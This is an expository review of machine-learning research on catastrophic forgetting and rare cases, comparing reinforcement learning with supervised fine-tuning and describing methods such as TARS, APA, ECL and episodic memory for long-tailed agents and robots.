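Learning a new task can erase a model's earlier abilities, and the two methods also differ in how much they erase. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They tried many training settings for each method to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. The models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning lost more as they improved on the new task, especially in mathematics.

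The researchers looked for a quantity that would predict the loss. The best was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task:

KL divergence = sum over answers of P₀(answer) × ln(P₀(answer) / P₁(answer))

Here P₀ is the probability that the original model gives an answer, and P₁ is the probability after training. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B. The original model gives A 60% of the time, B 20% and a wrong answer 20%. Reinforcement learning might change these to 74%, 25% and 1%. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions that all use B might change them to 1%, 98% and 1%. Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but the divergence is 0.43 after reinforcement learning and 2.74 after supervised fine-tuning.

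Shenfeld and colleagues tested how well the KL divergence predicts forgetting in a small network that had learned to recognise digits and items of clothing. They trained it to answer any even digit for an image of an even digit, and any odd digit for an image of an odd one. The KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of how far its parameters had moved accounted for 58% at most. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

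In the same small network, supervised training forgot even less than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the labels that kept the divergence as low as possible, so a reward objective is not essential to limiting forgetting. In another experiment, they trained a language model only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, and it forgot about as little as with GRPO. A method that learned from both right and wrong answers written by other models forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. The reduced forgetting came from on-policy training, in which the model learns from answers it has just produced, rather than from penalizing wrong answers.

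On-policy training changes a model gradually because the model can only learn from answers it already gives fairly often. This protects its existing abilities. Fine-tuning on a worked example can make the larger change needed to learn an unfamiliar solution, but it carries a greater risk of damaging those abilities.

Reinforcement learning does not always protect old abilities. When Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO and no supervised fine-tuning first, its score fell from 74.5 to 6.5 on a safety test and from 33.9 to 15.2 on a set of hard science questions. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting with general tests of language, knowledge and programming, which may miss the loss of rare facts. They also did not test reinforcement learning from stored experience, which many agents use. The stored actions may come from a much older policy.

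### Rare classes of image

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's average performance without improving its performance on rare cases. Park, Kim and Ro (2026), in *TARS*, tested this on photographs of birds, damselflies, farm pests and the squirrel family, where some species had many more training images than others. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to write the name of the species, then continued training with GRPO, rewarding correct names. On the squirrel family, GRPO raised overall accuracy from 57.4% to 59.3%, but accuracy on species with fewer than 20 training images fell from 42.9% to 42.1%.

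GRPO compares attempts at the same photograph, so nothing in its formula makes up for a species that has few photographs. TARS (short for "tailness-aware advantage rescaling") multiplies the advantages for each photograph by a weight that depends on its species:

tailness = (average images per species / images of this species × error rate)^γ

weight = tailness / median tailness, or 1 if that is larger

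The error rate is the fine-tuned model's error on training images of that species. For naming species, Park and colleagues set γ to 0.75, which makes up for only part of the difference in frequency. Suppose the species with median tailness has 139 images, about the average for the squirrel data, and an error rate of 40%. A species with 10 images and an error rate of 60% then gets a weight of about 9.8. Common species that the model already recognises well keep a weight of 1.

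With this weighting, accuracy on the rare squirrel species rose to 48.4% and overall accuracy to 62.7%. TARS also did better than GRPO on the rare classes of the other three collections. The table gives accuracy on the squirrel family for a newer model with 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Rare species | All species |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.4% | 63.0% |
| Then GRPO | 45.2% | 64.8% |
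| Then GRPO, showing every species equally often | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| Then TARS | 57.1% | 71.3% |

The scores for rare species all match multiples of 1/42, so the test probably had only about 42 photographs of them. In that case, GRPO's apparent harm would be a difference of three photographs, and TARS and equal sampling would differ by one. The results from several collections and starting models are better evidence than this table alone.

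Showing each class equally often during supervised fine-tuning is simpler than adding TARS, and it often helped rare classes more. When Park and colleagues balanced squirrel species this way, accuracy on the rare ones reached 54.8% before any reinforcement learning, which was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning followed by TARS. Balanced fine-tuning alone also did better on rare classes of birds and pests, but not damselflies. Adding TARS after balanced fine-tuning raised accuracy on the rare squirrel species to 60.3%.

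Because TARS measures the error rate on training images, it can give too little weight to a species whose few photographs the model has memorised. Updating the error rates during training slightly reduced accuracy on rare species, perhaps because the model was learning its training photographs without getting better at new ones. Like the weightings for hard problems, TARS has no effect when every attempt at a photograph earns the same reward, as happened with about 41% of the rare squirrel photographs at the start of reinforcement learning.

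## Experiments with agents whose experience is skewed

In the squirrel experiment, the researchers' fixed collection of photographs determined how many of each species the model saw. An agent instead gets its experience by acting in an environment. Some situations are rare because the environment seldom produces them, and others because the agent's behaviour seldom leads to them or ends them early.

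### How an agent skews its own experience

*Teaching a Robot Dog New Tricks* (2026) describes how a four-legged robot can collect less data on the skills it is bad at, even when its training program gives every skill the same number of attempts. An attempt at a mastered skill runs to the end, but an attempt at a skill it is bad at stops as soon as the robot fails. If the first lasts 1,000 steps and the second 50, the mastered skill supplies 20 times as much data.

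An agent can also neglect a situation that it meets as often as any other. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, analysed an agent that faces two situations equally often and has two possible actions, one right in each situation. The network has some parameters for each situation and one that they share, which makes the first action more likely in both. Using the shared parameter to do better in one situation therefore makes the agent worse in the other. If p₁ and p₂ are its success rates in the two situations, training changes p₁ in proportion to

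reward objective: p₁(1 − p₁) × [2p₁(1 − p₁) − p₂(1 − p₂)]

likelihood objective: p₁(1 − p₁) × [2(1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂)]

In each bracket, the first term comes from situation 1 and the second is interference from situation 2. Suppose the agent succeeds 10% of the time in situation 1 and 30% in situation 2. The bracket is then −0.03 with the reward objective, so the agent gets worse at situation 1 while it improves at situation 2. With the likelihood objective, the bracket is 1.1 and the agent improves at both.

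With the reward objective, performance in situation 1 can recover only when the agent has nearly mastered situation 2 and the interference fades. By then, successes in situation 1 may be so rare that learning almost stops. In simulations that started from low success rates, about a fifth of the runs slowed almost to a standstill at some point. The stalling disappeared when Schaul and colleagues gave each situation its own network, made the agent act at random instead of following its policy, or trained it on the right answers. With eight situations, the agent stalled several times, and each stall lasted far longer than the one before.

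Chan and colleagues suspected that skew in the environment makes this kind of skew worse, and the same equations suggest how. Suppose situation 1 comes up in a fifth of episodes and the agent succeeds in 5% of those. If each term is weighted by its situation's frequency, the likelihood objective starts to improve the agent's performance in situation 1 once it succeeds in the common situation about half the time, while the reward objective does so only once it succeeds there about 98% of the time.

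### Three Zipfian environments

To measure the effect of skew in the environment, Chan and colleagues built three simulated worlds with Zipfian distributions of objects, maps or tasks. They trained agents on the skewed distribution and then tested them separately on the rarest fifth of cases.

| Environment | What varies in frequency | α | Rare test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playroom, lifting | 50 objects | 3 | 10 rarest objects |
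| Playroom, putting | 50 objects | 2 | 10 rarest objects |
| Gridworld | 20 maps, with 20 target objects on each | 2 for both | 4 rarest objects on the 4 rarest maps |
| Labyrinth | 30 tasks | 1 | 6 rarest tasks |

In the lifting task, the agent must lift whichever of three objects in a room the instruction names. Agents succeeded in 97 to 100% of training episodes. On the rarest objects, the basic agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. An agent that had learned 39% of the rare objects and guessed on the rest would get the same score. When all 50 objects appeared equally often, the basic agent scored 65%, not much better, because most of the 50 are rare at α = 3.

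The rarest objects appeared more often than the exponent alone would imply, because the three objects in a room always differed. With such draws, the rarest object would have been present in about one episode in 8,000 and the one to lift in about one in 25,000. The other two objects in those episodes were nearly always common, so an agent that knew the common objects could find the rare one by elimination, which may partly explain why the training scores were so high. In the rare test, all three objects were rare, so elimination no longer worked.

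In the putting task, the agent has to put a named object in one of two places, so a guess is right about one time in six. The agent practised putting with only the ten most common objects and learned the names of the rest by lifting them. To put a rare object in the right place, it therefore had to combine two things it had learned separately. The basic agent scored 0.62 on all objects and 0.49 on the rarest. *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) used a similar room and task without a deliberate skew, and its agent was over 90% accurate at placing objects it had only ever lifted. Differences between the two set-ups may account for some of the gap, but the comparison suggests that skew makes this kind of generalisation harder.

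The gridworld is a map of nine rooms, and the agent sees only the squares near it. A picture in the corner shows which object to find, and touching any other object ends the episode without a reward. The most common combination of map and object makes up 39% of episodes, while the sixteen combinations in the rare test account for about one episode in 18,000 in total. The basic agent scored 0.85 in training, 0.69 when all combinations were equally likely and 0.24 on the rarest. Nothing on a map moves, so an agent can solve a familiar case by memorising the route. In an unfamiliar case, it could still explore until it saw an object matching the picture. The low score on the rarest combinations suggests that the agent had mostly memorised routes and had not learned to search reliably.

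The labyrinth results show no such gap. The labyrinth has 30 tasks, including exploring mazes, following instructions and playing laser tag, and a score of 1 means human-level performance. The basic agent scored 0.31 on all tasks in equal proportions and 0.32 on the six rarest. When Chan and colleagues reversed the order, so that the most common tasks became the rarest, the scores were 0.31 and 0.35. One reason may be the milder skew, since at α = 1 the six rarest tasks still make up 5.5% of episodes. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so the agent may score well on a rare task simply because it is easy.

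### Changing the algorithm, losses and memory

Chan and colleagues then varied one part of the agent at a time. Their basic agent used IMPALA, a policy-gradient algorithm, with an LSTM as its memory. The table gives scores on the rare tests.

| Agent | Lifting | Putting | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA with an LSTM | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| V-MPO, another policy-gradient algorithm | 0.40 | 0.00 | not reported |
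| R2D2, which learns from replayed experience | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| IMPALA, also reconstructing images | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| IMPALA, also reconstructing images and instructions | 0.66 | 0.58 | no instructions |
| IMPALA without a memory | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| IMPALA with a transformer | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

Each figure is the median of only three runs, and some runs varied widely. For the transformer on the putting task, the typical deviation was 0.24. Chan and colleagues warn against reading much into differences between the agents. They chose the training settings using only performance on the skewed training data, as a developer unaware of the problem would. V-MPO's low scores may reflect poor settings, because it also failed to learn the putting task in training.

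R2D2 used prioritised replay, which repeats the most surprising stored experiences more often. Without prioritisation, its score in the putting task fell from 0.44 to 0.36 on rare objects and from 0.61 to 0.51 on all objects. Prioritisation therefore seems to have helped learning in general, with no special benefit for rare objects. Strengthening the prioritisation made little difference.

Reconstruction losses gave the most consistent gains. An extra network was trained to reproduce the current image or instruction from the agent's memory, and its errors also updated the agent's parameters. This gives the agent a learning target at every step, even in an episode where it picks up the wrong object. In the lifting task, the score on rare objects rose from 0.59 to 0.66, while the score on all objects hardly changed. BYOL, a method that predicts the agent's internal representations instead of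 images or words, did not help, perhaps because Chan and colleagues had not tuned it to these worlds.

Replacing the LSTM with a transformer gave little benefit. In the gridworld, the transformer scored higher across all cases (0.82 against 0.69) but about the same on the rarest. On the rarest labyrinth tasks, it scored 0.05 against the LSTM's 0.32, though adding reconstruction losses raised its score to 0.29. This suggests that reward alone had not taught the transformer to represent its observations well enough.

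These results are a poor guide to what large transformers can do. The agent's transformer had four layers, and four ordinary layers of that width contain about 13 million parameters. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, language models of about this size were among those that struggled to retain rare tasks. The test also left little for attention to contribute, since attention retrieves information from the context. To lift a rare object, the agent needs the meaning of its name, which nothing else in the episode supplies, so the transformer must have stored that meaning in its weights.

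Fernandes, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) found an even larger gap in *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments*, which used a smaller version of the gridworld with 10 maps of 10 objects each. Their basic IMPALA agent scored 88% in training, 41% over all cases and 0% on the rarest. Reconstructing images raised the score over all cases to 46% but left the rare score at 0%. They had less computing power than Chan and colleagues and could not reproduce that group's exact results on the original 20 maps.

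The test on rare examples covered only four cases, two objects on each of two maps. Agents with a memory of earlier episodes scored about 25%, and other settings produced scores close to 0% or 50%. One would expect such scores if an agent either knows the route in a given case or does not. A rise from 0% to 25% may therefore mean that the agent learned one more route.

### An agent and a classifier on the same objects

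Chan and colleagues expected a supervised classifier to do better on rare objects than an agent, because an agent can further skew its own experience. To test this, they put two objects in the playroom, one on the left and one on the right. The agent had to walk to the named object. The classifier, trained with a likelihood objective, had to answer "left" or "right" from the first image alone.

| | Training distribution | All objects equally | Rare objects |
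|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Classifier | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.50, so both had learned only about 30% of the rare objects. The two also improved at similar rates per update. Chan and colleagues suggest that the agent's extra views of each object made up for the skew it added.

Hill and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. They trained agents to move objects onto a bed, then tested them on objects they had never practised moving there. Agents that saw the whole of a flat grid from above scored 0.40. Agents whose view showed only part of the grid and moved with them scored 0.60, close to the 0.63 of agents in a 3D room. Hill and colleagues also list the variety of images an agent sees over time as one factor that helped it generalise.

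But their test concerned new combinations of an action and an object, not rare objects. It also doesn't show that extra views cancelled out a disadvantage of learning by reward. That would require the two effects to be almost equal in size, both on rare objects and on all objects. This is possible, but it is simpler to suppose that neither effect was large. Researchers could test this by training the classifier on every image the agent sees on its walk. If extra views had been offsetting a disadvantage, the classifier should then outperform the agent.

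The agent also had little chance to skew its experience in this task, because the environment chose both objects and the name in every episode, whatever the agent had done before. An agent that always walked to the wrong object would still meet rare objects as often as one that always chose correctly.

The scores may also be similar because the agent chooses between only two objects. It can learn to walk up to objects by practising on common ones, and will then choose correctly about half the time even if it doesn't know the name. At that pass rate, the reward objective's slope is half the likelihood objective's, and an optimiser like Adam can largely remove this difference. A failed attempt is also almost as informative as a correct one, because if the object on the left is wrong, the one on the right must be correct. In the ImageNet experiment in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*,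 by contrast, the untrained network guessed correctly about once in 1,000 attempts, and plain reinforcement learning made almost no progress.

If this inference is right, the finding task was close to the easiest possible case for a reward objective, and the agent should fall behind the classifier in a room with 20 objects. But the comparison shows that the reward objective cannot be the only reason agents neglect rare objects, because the classifier was given the right answer every time and neglected them too.

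### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Many robots learn without a reward, by imitation from recordings of people controlling them. In *Beyond the Majority*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when some tasks have far fewer recordings than others. They used MiniVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. It is built on a language model with half a billion parameters and learns to predict the demonstrated movement, much as a language model predicts the next token.

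They fine-tuned it on ten simulated tasks, first with 38 to 47 demonstrations of each and then with a skewed set of 5 to 46 each. The table shows six of the tasks.

| Task | Demonstrations (balanced, skewed) | Success with balanced set | Success with skewed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the bowl next to the plate onto the plate | 46, 46 | 78.9% | 56.7% |
| Put the ketchup in the basket | 42, 15 | 67.8% | 56.7% |
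| Put the soup in the basket | 47, 11 | 68.9% | 14.4% |
| Put the bowl on the cabinet | 47, 8 | 52.2% | 0% |
| Put the wine bottle on the cabinet | 45, 6 | 30.0% | 4.4% |
| Put the wine bottle on the rack | 38, 5 | 11.1% | 0% |

Average success over all ten tasks fell from 52% to 26.5%. A transformer trained with a likelihood objective can therefore fail on rare tasks, as the agents did.

Part of the drop comes from the smaller size of the skewed set, which has 154 demonstrations instead of 435. The robot got worse even at the first task, for which it still had all 46 demonstrations. Zhu and colleagues could have separated the effects of size and skew with a third set of about 15 demonstrations per task. Their rare tasks also differ from the rare playroom objects, which make up a smaller share of training but appear in more varied examples. The wine-bottle-on-rack task makes up 3% of the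 skewed set, with only five demonstrations. The playroom agent has to lift the rarest object in only 0.004% of episodes, but that is still 40 times in a million episodes, in a different arrangement each time.

This difference may explain why showing the rare tasks more often did not help. Zhu and colleagues sampled each task in proportion to its number of demonstrations raised to the power q, where q = 1 leaves the data unchanged and smaller values make it more even. At q = 0.25, the rarest task's share rose from 3.2% to 7.9%, but the average success rate barely changed, from 26.5% to 27.1%. At q = 0.5 and q = 0.75, it was 25.1%. The robot saw the same five recordings more often, which added no new positions or angles. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li had found that repeating one wording of a biography did not make its facts usable to a language model.

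*ABot-M0* (2026) reports that more even sampling did help in robot pre-training. Its developers combined several collections of robot data and compared ways of sampling from them. Giving each task an equal chance of being sampled worked better than giving each recording an equal chance, both on different robots and on later tasks. In a large mixture, an under-sampled task may still have many varied recordings that have barely been used in training, whereas Zhu and colleagues had only a handful to repeat.

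### Why rare robot tasks fail, and two remedies

Zhu and colleagues split each attempt into two phases, approaching the object and carrying out the rest of the task, to find out where the robot went wrong. For the seven rarer tasks, training on the skewed set made the robot about 4.0 times as likely on average to fail in the approach. It made attempts that reached the object about 1.6 times as likely to fail in the rest of the task. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a lack of data mainly damages the robot's ability to judge where the object is.

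The ratios exaggerate the difference between the phases. With the balanced set, the robot seldom failed to reach an object, so the approach failure rate could increase by a large factor. Failure in the second phase was already common with that set, and its rate could not rise above 100%. On the wine-bottle-on-rack task, it rose from 88% to 100%, a ratio of only 1.14. In the four rarest tasks, the skew-trained robot failed in 84 to 100% of the attempts in which it had reached the object, so fixing only the approach would do little for those tasks.

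Zhu and colleagues' remedy, Approaching-Phase Augmentation (APA), targets the approach. It takes the approach from a demonstration of a common task, replaces the object in the images with one from a rare task, and labels the new clip "approach the" followed by the object's name. It also adds an approach step to the start of the original instructions so that the original and new examples match. With both changes, average success rose from 26.5% to 36.1%. Using only the new clips or only the new instructions made almost no difference. On a real robot arm, with six tasks and 4 to 20 demonstrations of each, average success rose from 39.1% to 54.1%.

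Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies*, argue instead that these failures occur when a robot cannot link a rare instruction to what it sees and falls back on movements from common tasks. They placed two objects on either side of a container and gave the robot up to 20 times as many demonstrations with one object as with the other. The scarcer the demonstrations with the second object, the more often the robot started towards the first when told to pick up the second. Hiding the relevant part of the image made this mistake more likely. The preference reversed when the researchers swapped the objects' roles, so it was not a bias towards one side. This is a form of interference in which training on the common task gives the robot a default action for the rare one.

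Their remedy, ECL, makes the robot rely more on the relevant part of the image. During training, the program finds the 10% of image patches that matter most for both the instruction and the movement, and hides them. It then compares the model's outputs with and without those patches:

contrast = output with the full image − 0.3 × output with the patches hidden

Training pushes this contrast, as well as the ordinary output, towards the demonstrated movement. Whatever the model would have done without seeing the object counts against it, so it has to get more of the answer from the object itself. The weight on this extra loss depends on how rare the task is:

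weight = (most demonstrations of any task − demonstrations of this task) / (most − fewest)

In the skewed set, a task with 46 demonstrations gets a weight of 0, one with 15 gets 0.76, and one with 5 gets 1.

Chen and colleagues used the same demonstrations as Zhu and colleagues and compared the two remedies on MiniVLA.

| Training | All ten tasks | Three rarest tasks | Rarest task |
|---|---|---|---|
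| Skewed set | 40.8% | 16.2% | 0% |
| With APA | 44.8% | 11.3% | 1.3% |
| With ECL | 53.0% | 23.5% | 2.4% |

APA raised the average success rate but lowered it on the three rarest tasks, as one might expect if most failures on those tasks come after the approach. ECL did better, but most of its gain on those three tasks came from putting the wine bottle on the cabinet, where success rose from 38.1% to 54.3%. Neither method achieved much on the task with five demonstrations. In tests of two models on two real robot arms, ECL had a higher average than APA in all four combinations.

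The sizes of these gains are uncertain. With the same model and the same skewed demonstrations, the robot without either remedy averaged 26.5% in one study and 40.8% in the other, a larger difference than either remedy made. The results also differ for the most common task, which has 46 demonstrations in both the skewed and the balanced set. Zhu and colleagues found that the robot did worse at this task with the skewed set than with the balanced one (56.7% against 78.9%), while Chen and colleagues found that it did better (68.4% against 56.6%), so it is unclear whether extra demonstrations of other tasks help or harm performance on a common one.

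Rare cases can also occur within a single task. Chen and colleagues trained a robot to put a green block into a box, with 50 demonstrations of one arrangement of the surrounding objects and as few as 5 of another. Success was generally lower for rarer arrangements. ECL helped only a little, raising average success by 2.9 percentage points in simulation (to 37.6%) and by 5.8 on a real arm (to 34.3%). Counting demonstrations only by task would hide this imbalance, because the green-block task has 125 in total.

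## Letting agents consult past episodes

Five demonstrations were too few to train a robot to do a rare task. But the robot could keep the recordings and consult them whenever the task came up, as a language model consults a document in its prompt. It would have to be able to use a recording in its input and find the right one among everything it had stored.

### Learning a new game from demonstrations

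In *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer can learn a new game from demonstrations in its input, with no further training. They used MiniHack, a set of dungeon tasks, and Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games, both of which generate new levels automatically. They trained transformers on 12 of the Procgen games, including one about fish that eat smaller fish, and tested them on the other four, including one about a ninja who jumps between ledges and avoids bombs. For MiniHack, they also trained on 12 tasks, and the main test used four others: two large mazes, and two corridors that end in a fork where the right path depends on a cue from the start of the episode.

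Raparthy and colleagues trained expert players by reinforcement learning, recorded their games, and then trained the transformers to predict the experts' actions. This is a likelihood objective, so the transformers themselves never learned from rewards.

Earlier transformers of this kind trained on one episode at a time, predicting each action from the steps before it. An agent rarely sees the same state twice in an episode, so the earlier steps seldom show what to do next, and training does little to teach the network to look for an example. Raparthy and colleagues instead put several whole episodes in each training sequence. They define trajectory burstiness as the probability that a sequence contains at least two episodes from the same level, by analogy with the bursty image sequences that had taught transformers to use context. At a burstiness of 1, the network can often predict an action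 from what the expert did in another episode of the same level.

In a comparison of the two methods, both kinds of transformer learned from expert recordings of 100,000 levels of one MiniHack task, walking through six rooms. Each then received one demonstration of a new task, a labyrinth. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, and each bump into a wall subtracted 0.01. The transformer trained on several episodes at a time averaged 0.78. The one trained on single episodes averaged −0.32, the score of an agent that hits a wall 32 times and never reaches the goal. Both had the same training settings, so attention alone was not enough for an agent to use a demonstration without training sequences in which other episodes were useful.

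The demonstration came from the same level that the agent then had to play, so an agent could have succeeded by copying it. To prevent this, the researchers made the controls unreliable, so the game sometimes repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent that only copied would soon reach a state missing from the demonstration. On the four main MiniHack tests, the transformer did better than a lookup table that repeated the demonstrated action whenever the current state appeared in the demonstration. On Plunder, a Procgen game about firing at pirate ships, the two did about equally well.

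Training with unreliable controls also seemed to help. In the labyrinth, transformers trained this way scored 0.85 with unreliable controls at test time and 0.96 with reliable ones, compared with 0.71 and 0.82 for transformers trained with reliable controls. Reliable controls produce identical episodes, which can teach a network only to copy. However, the scores varied considerably between the three runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

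The agent scored higher with more demonstrations. Training on more levels and using larger networks also helped, up to a point. To find out why the agent still did badly on some new tasks, Raparthy and colleagues measured how often it took the demonstrated action in states that appeared in the demonstration.

| New MiniHack tasks | Followed the demonstration | Score | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
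| Labyrinth, corridor with two paths | Often | High | Learned from the demonstration |
| Two large mazes | Seldom | High | Used what it had learned in a smaller training maze |
| Narrow river, corridor with four paths | Often | Low | A single mistake could not be undone |
| Lava crossing, large hide-and-seek | Seldom | Low | Too different from the training tasks |

As the river and the four-path corridor show, an agent has to choose well at every step. If it does so 98% of the time in a task where any mistake is fatal, it survives 50 steps only 36% of the time. A language model answering a question from its prompt does not usually face this difficulty, because it may need to find just one item once.

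### Latent learning

An agent's past episodes seldom show the exact task it has to do, as a demonstration does. For example, a delivery robot may pass a fire extinguisher every day on its way elsewhere but need it only once.

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) studies whether networks can use such information. Latent learning means learning something that an experience contains but its task does not require. The term comes from experiments with rats in the first half of the twentieth century. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed in a maze. When researchers later put them back in the maze hungry, the rats ran straight to the food.

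The later task is rare in the strictest sense because it never occurred in training, so the learner has had no practice using the information, even if the information is common.

Fine-tuned Gemini models had shown this weakness when they could not name the director of a fictional film because the training sentence had put the name first. Lampinen and colleagues then trained networks from scratch, to control everything the networks saw, and built several tests of the same weakness.

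In the codebook test, each of 4,096 codebooks maps 40 symbols to codes. A training document gives a codebook's name, followed by its full list of symbols and codes, a message and its encoded version, or both. For some codebooks, certain symbols appear in the list but never in a training message. The test is to encode a message made entirely of those symbols, given only the codebook's name.

The reversal test uses 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations, each with an opposite, such as "fiercer than" and "meeker than". The network trains on 20,000 statements and on the reversed form of all but 200 of them. It then has to complete the 200 reversed statements left out of training.

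An ordinary transformer scored close to zero on both tests. It had stored the information it needed but could not apply it in a new way. It could recite a codebook from its name, including the unused symbols, and it could encode a message with those symbols when the codebook was in its input.

### Latent learning in a maze

The third test closely follows the rat experiments. It adapts the Zipfian gridworld to mazes that each contain 20 objects. The agent practises walking to 15 of them and often passes the other five, which become goals only when the agent is tested.

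Lampinen and colleagues built one version for imitation learning and one for reinforcement learning. They differ in more than the objective.

| | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent learns from | Optimal routes, by predicting the next token | Rewards, plus reconstructing what it sees and reads |
| Training mazes | 100, equally common | 3,072, Zipfian with α = 1 |
| Rooms per maze | 25 | 49 |
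| Observations | Text characters | Pixels |
| Goals in one episode | 1 | 5 |

Both kinds of agent did much worse on the five unpractised objects than on the other fifteen. They still succeeded sometimes, because an agent wandering around a maze can come across the object by chance. The reconstruction task had made the reinforcement-learning agent keep information about everything it saw, so its poor score does not mean it had ignored the objects it passed.

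### Supplying the right episode

Lampinen and colleagues then gave each network an oracle, a program with built-in information about which past experiences were relevant. During training and testing, the oracle put at least one relevant document or episode in the network's input. Except in the imitation maze, it also added randomly chosen ones, for a total of three to seven. The network did not train to predict the retrieved material, so it got no extra practice on it.

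With the oracle, the transformer nearly solved the codebook and reversal tests. In control experiments, training on larger batches without retrieval did not help, so the benefit did not come from processing more text at each step. Retrieving irrelevant documents did not help either, so the benefit did not come from seeing each statement in more varied contexts.

In the mazes, retrieval helped both kinds of agent with the unpractised objects, but they still did far worse on these than on the practised ones. Recalling a code takes one step, whereas an agent in a maze has to work out a long route to an object from an episode in which it was heading somewhere else. Technical limits may also have held the reinforcement-learning agent back, since it retrieved memory states that an earlier version of its network had written. The test covered only the most common mazes, so it does not show whether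 retrieval helps in mazes the agent has rarely visited.

Retrieval worked well only if the training data gave the network practice in using its context. In the reversal test, an eighth of the documents stated a relation in both directions, which lets a network learn how the two are connected. Without those documents, the transformer with an oracle got only about 12% of the withheld reversals right. On the codebooks, removing the documents that contained both a list and a message similarly reduced the score to about 6%. The reinforcement-learning agent needed episodes with several goals in the same maze, where what it saw on the way to the first goal could help it reach the third. When each episode had a single goal, the agent learned the practised objects but failed on the others, even with retrieval.

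The imitation agent benefited from retrieval with one goal per episode and only 100 mazes. The reinforcement-learning agent did poorly under either of those conditions. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the objectives or the form of the observations may explain the difference, but leave the question open. The imitation agent also had an easier job, because its oracle supplied only relevant episodes that began at or near the agent's current position. So the comparison does not establish that learning from reward makes memories harder to use.

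In a further test, on a larger invented world of animals and objects, the ordinary transformer did fairly well without retrieval on questions it could answer from similar cases. If most things that resemble an eagle have wings, for example, a network can guess that eagles have wings without having read it. Retrieval gave a clearer advantage when the researchers removed these clues. A model therefore needs stored episodes for arbitrary details, but may not need them for rare cases that follow the pattern of common ones.

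### Finding rare memories without an oracle

A real agent has to decide for itself what to store and look up. Fernandes and colleagues designed a memory for this purpose that has two stores and is designed to favour rare situations.

Recent observations first enter a "familiarity" buffer. There, the program adds noise to each image and blacks out a random rectangle, and the network trains to recognise that the original and the altered copy belong together. It learns this sooner for scenes it sees often. The program keeps a running average of each image's loss:

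new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × latest loss

where β sets how slowly the average changes. Images whose average stays high count as rare, and the program regularly copies the highest-scoring ones into a second store, the episodic memory. With each image, it saves the state of the agent's LSTM at that moment. A high loss is only indirect evidence of rarity, since some common scenes may simply be hard to tell apart.

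When the agent acts, it finds the stored situations most similar to its current one and averages their saved LSTM states, with weights roughly proportional to 1/distance². If it finds two situations, at distances 1 and 3, the closer one gets about 90% of the weight. The LSTM receives the average as an extra input, which restores some of the information it held the last time the agent was in a similar situation.

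Fernandes and colleagues tested the design in three skewed environments: their small version of the gridworld, a 3D world with seven maps of five objects, and six of the labyrinth tasks. The table gives success rates when every case is equally likely.

| Agent | Gridworld | 3D world | Labyrinth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No episodic memory | 41% | 66% | 28% |
| Episodic memory | 51% | 74% | 45% |
| With image matching, memories chosen at random | 52% | 74% | 49% |
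| With image matching, rare memories preferred | 66% | 80% | 54% |

Having a memory helped in each environment, and preferring rare situations added another 5 to 14 percentage points. In the gridworld, much of that extra gain came from moderately rare cases, and the preference made no difference on the four rarest.

On the rarest cases in the 3D world, the score rose from 33% without a memory to 43% with one and 56% with the preference for rare situations. But the rarest cases were the rarest fifth, which is only one of the five objects and one or two of the seven maps, so the scores over all cases are better evidence that the method works.

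Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, measured the effect of retrieval on rare items more precisely, though in language models. They tested whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, and sorted the sentences by how common their words are. They then added a store of passages from training text, together with the word that followed each one. To predict a word, the model looks up the stored passages most similar to the current one and combines two predictions:

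probability = 0.25 × (share of similar passages followed by this word) + 0.75 × (model's own probability)

The share counts closer matches more heavily. The table shows accuracy for GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Guessing would score 50%.

| Type of sentence | Common words, without and with retrieval | Rare words, without and with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb agreement | 96%, 95% | 71%, 83% |
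| Questions with "who", "what" and so on | 93%, 93% | 69%, 74% |
| Relative clauses | 89%, 95% | 41%, 70% |

Retrieval helped much more with rare words than with common ones, narrowing the gap between them without closing it. The most useful passages had the same grammatical structure as the test sentence. Passages that only resembled it in meaning mostly didn't help. This is a warning for anyone building a memory for agents, because the past episode an agent needs may look quite unlike its present situation. Liu and Kim also cite a finding that this kind of retrieval does not help models predict rare words in ordinary text, so the benefit may depend on the task.

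### Language-model agents that reuse past runs

A language model that uses tools or acts in a simulated world can store its past runs as text and read the relevant ones before a new task. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) lists retaining rare patterns and error cases as one benefit of such a memory. Few experiments measure this benefit directly, but several are relevant to it.

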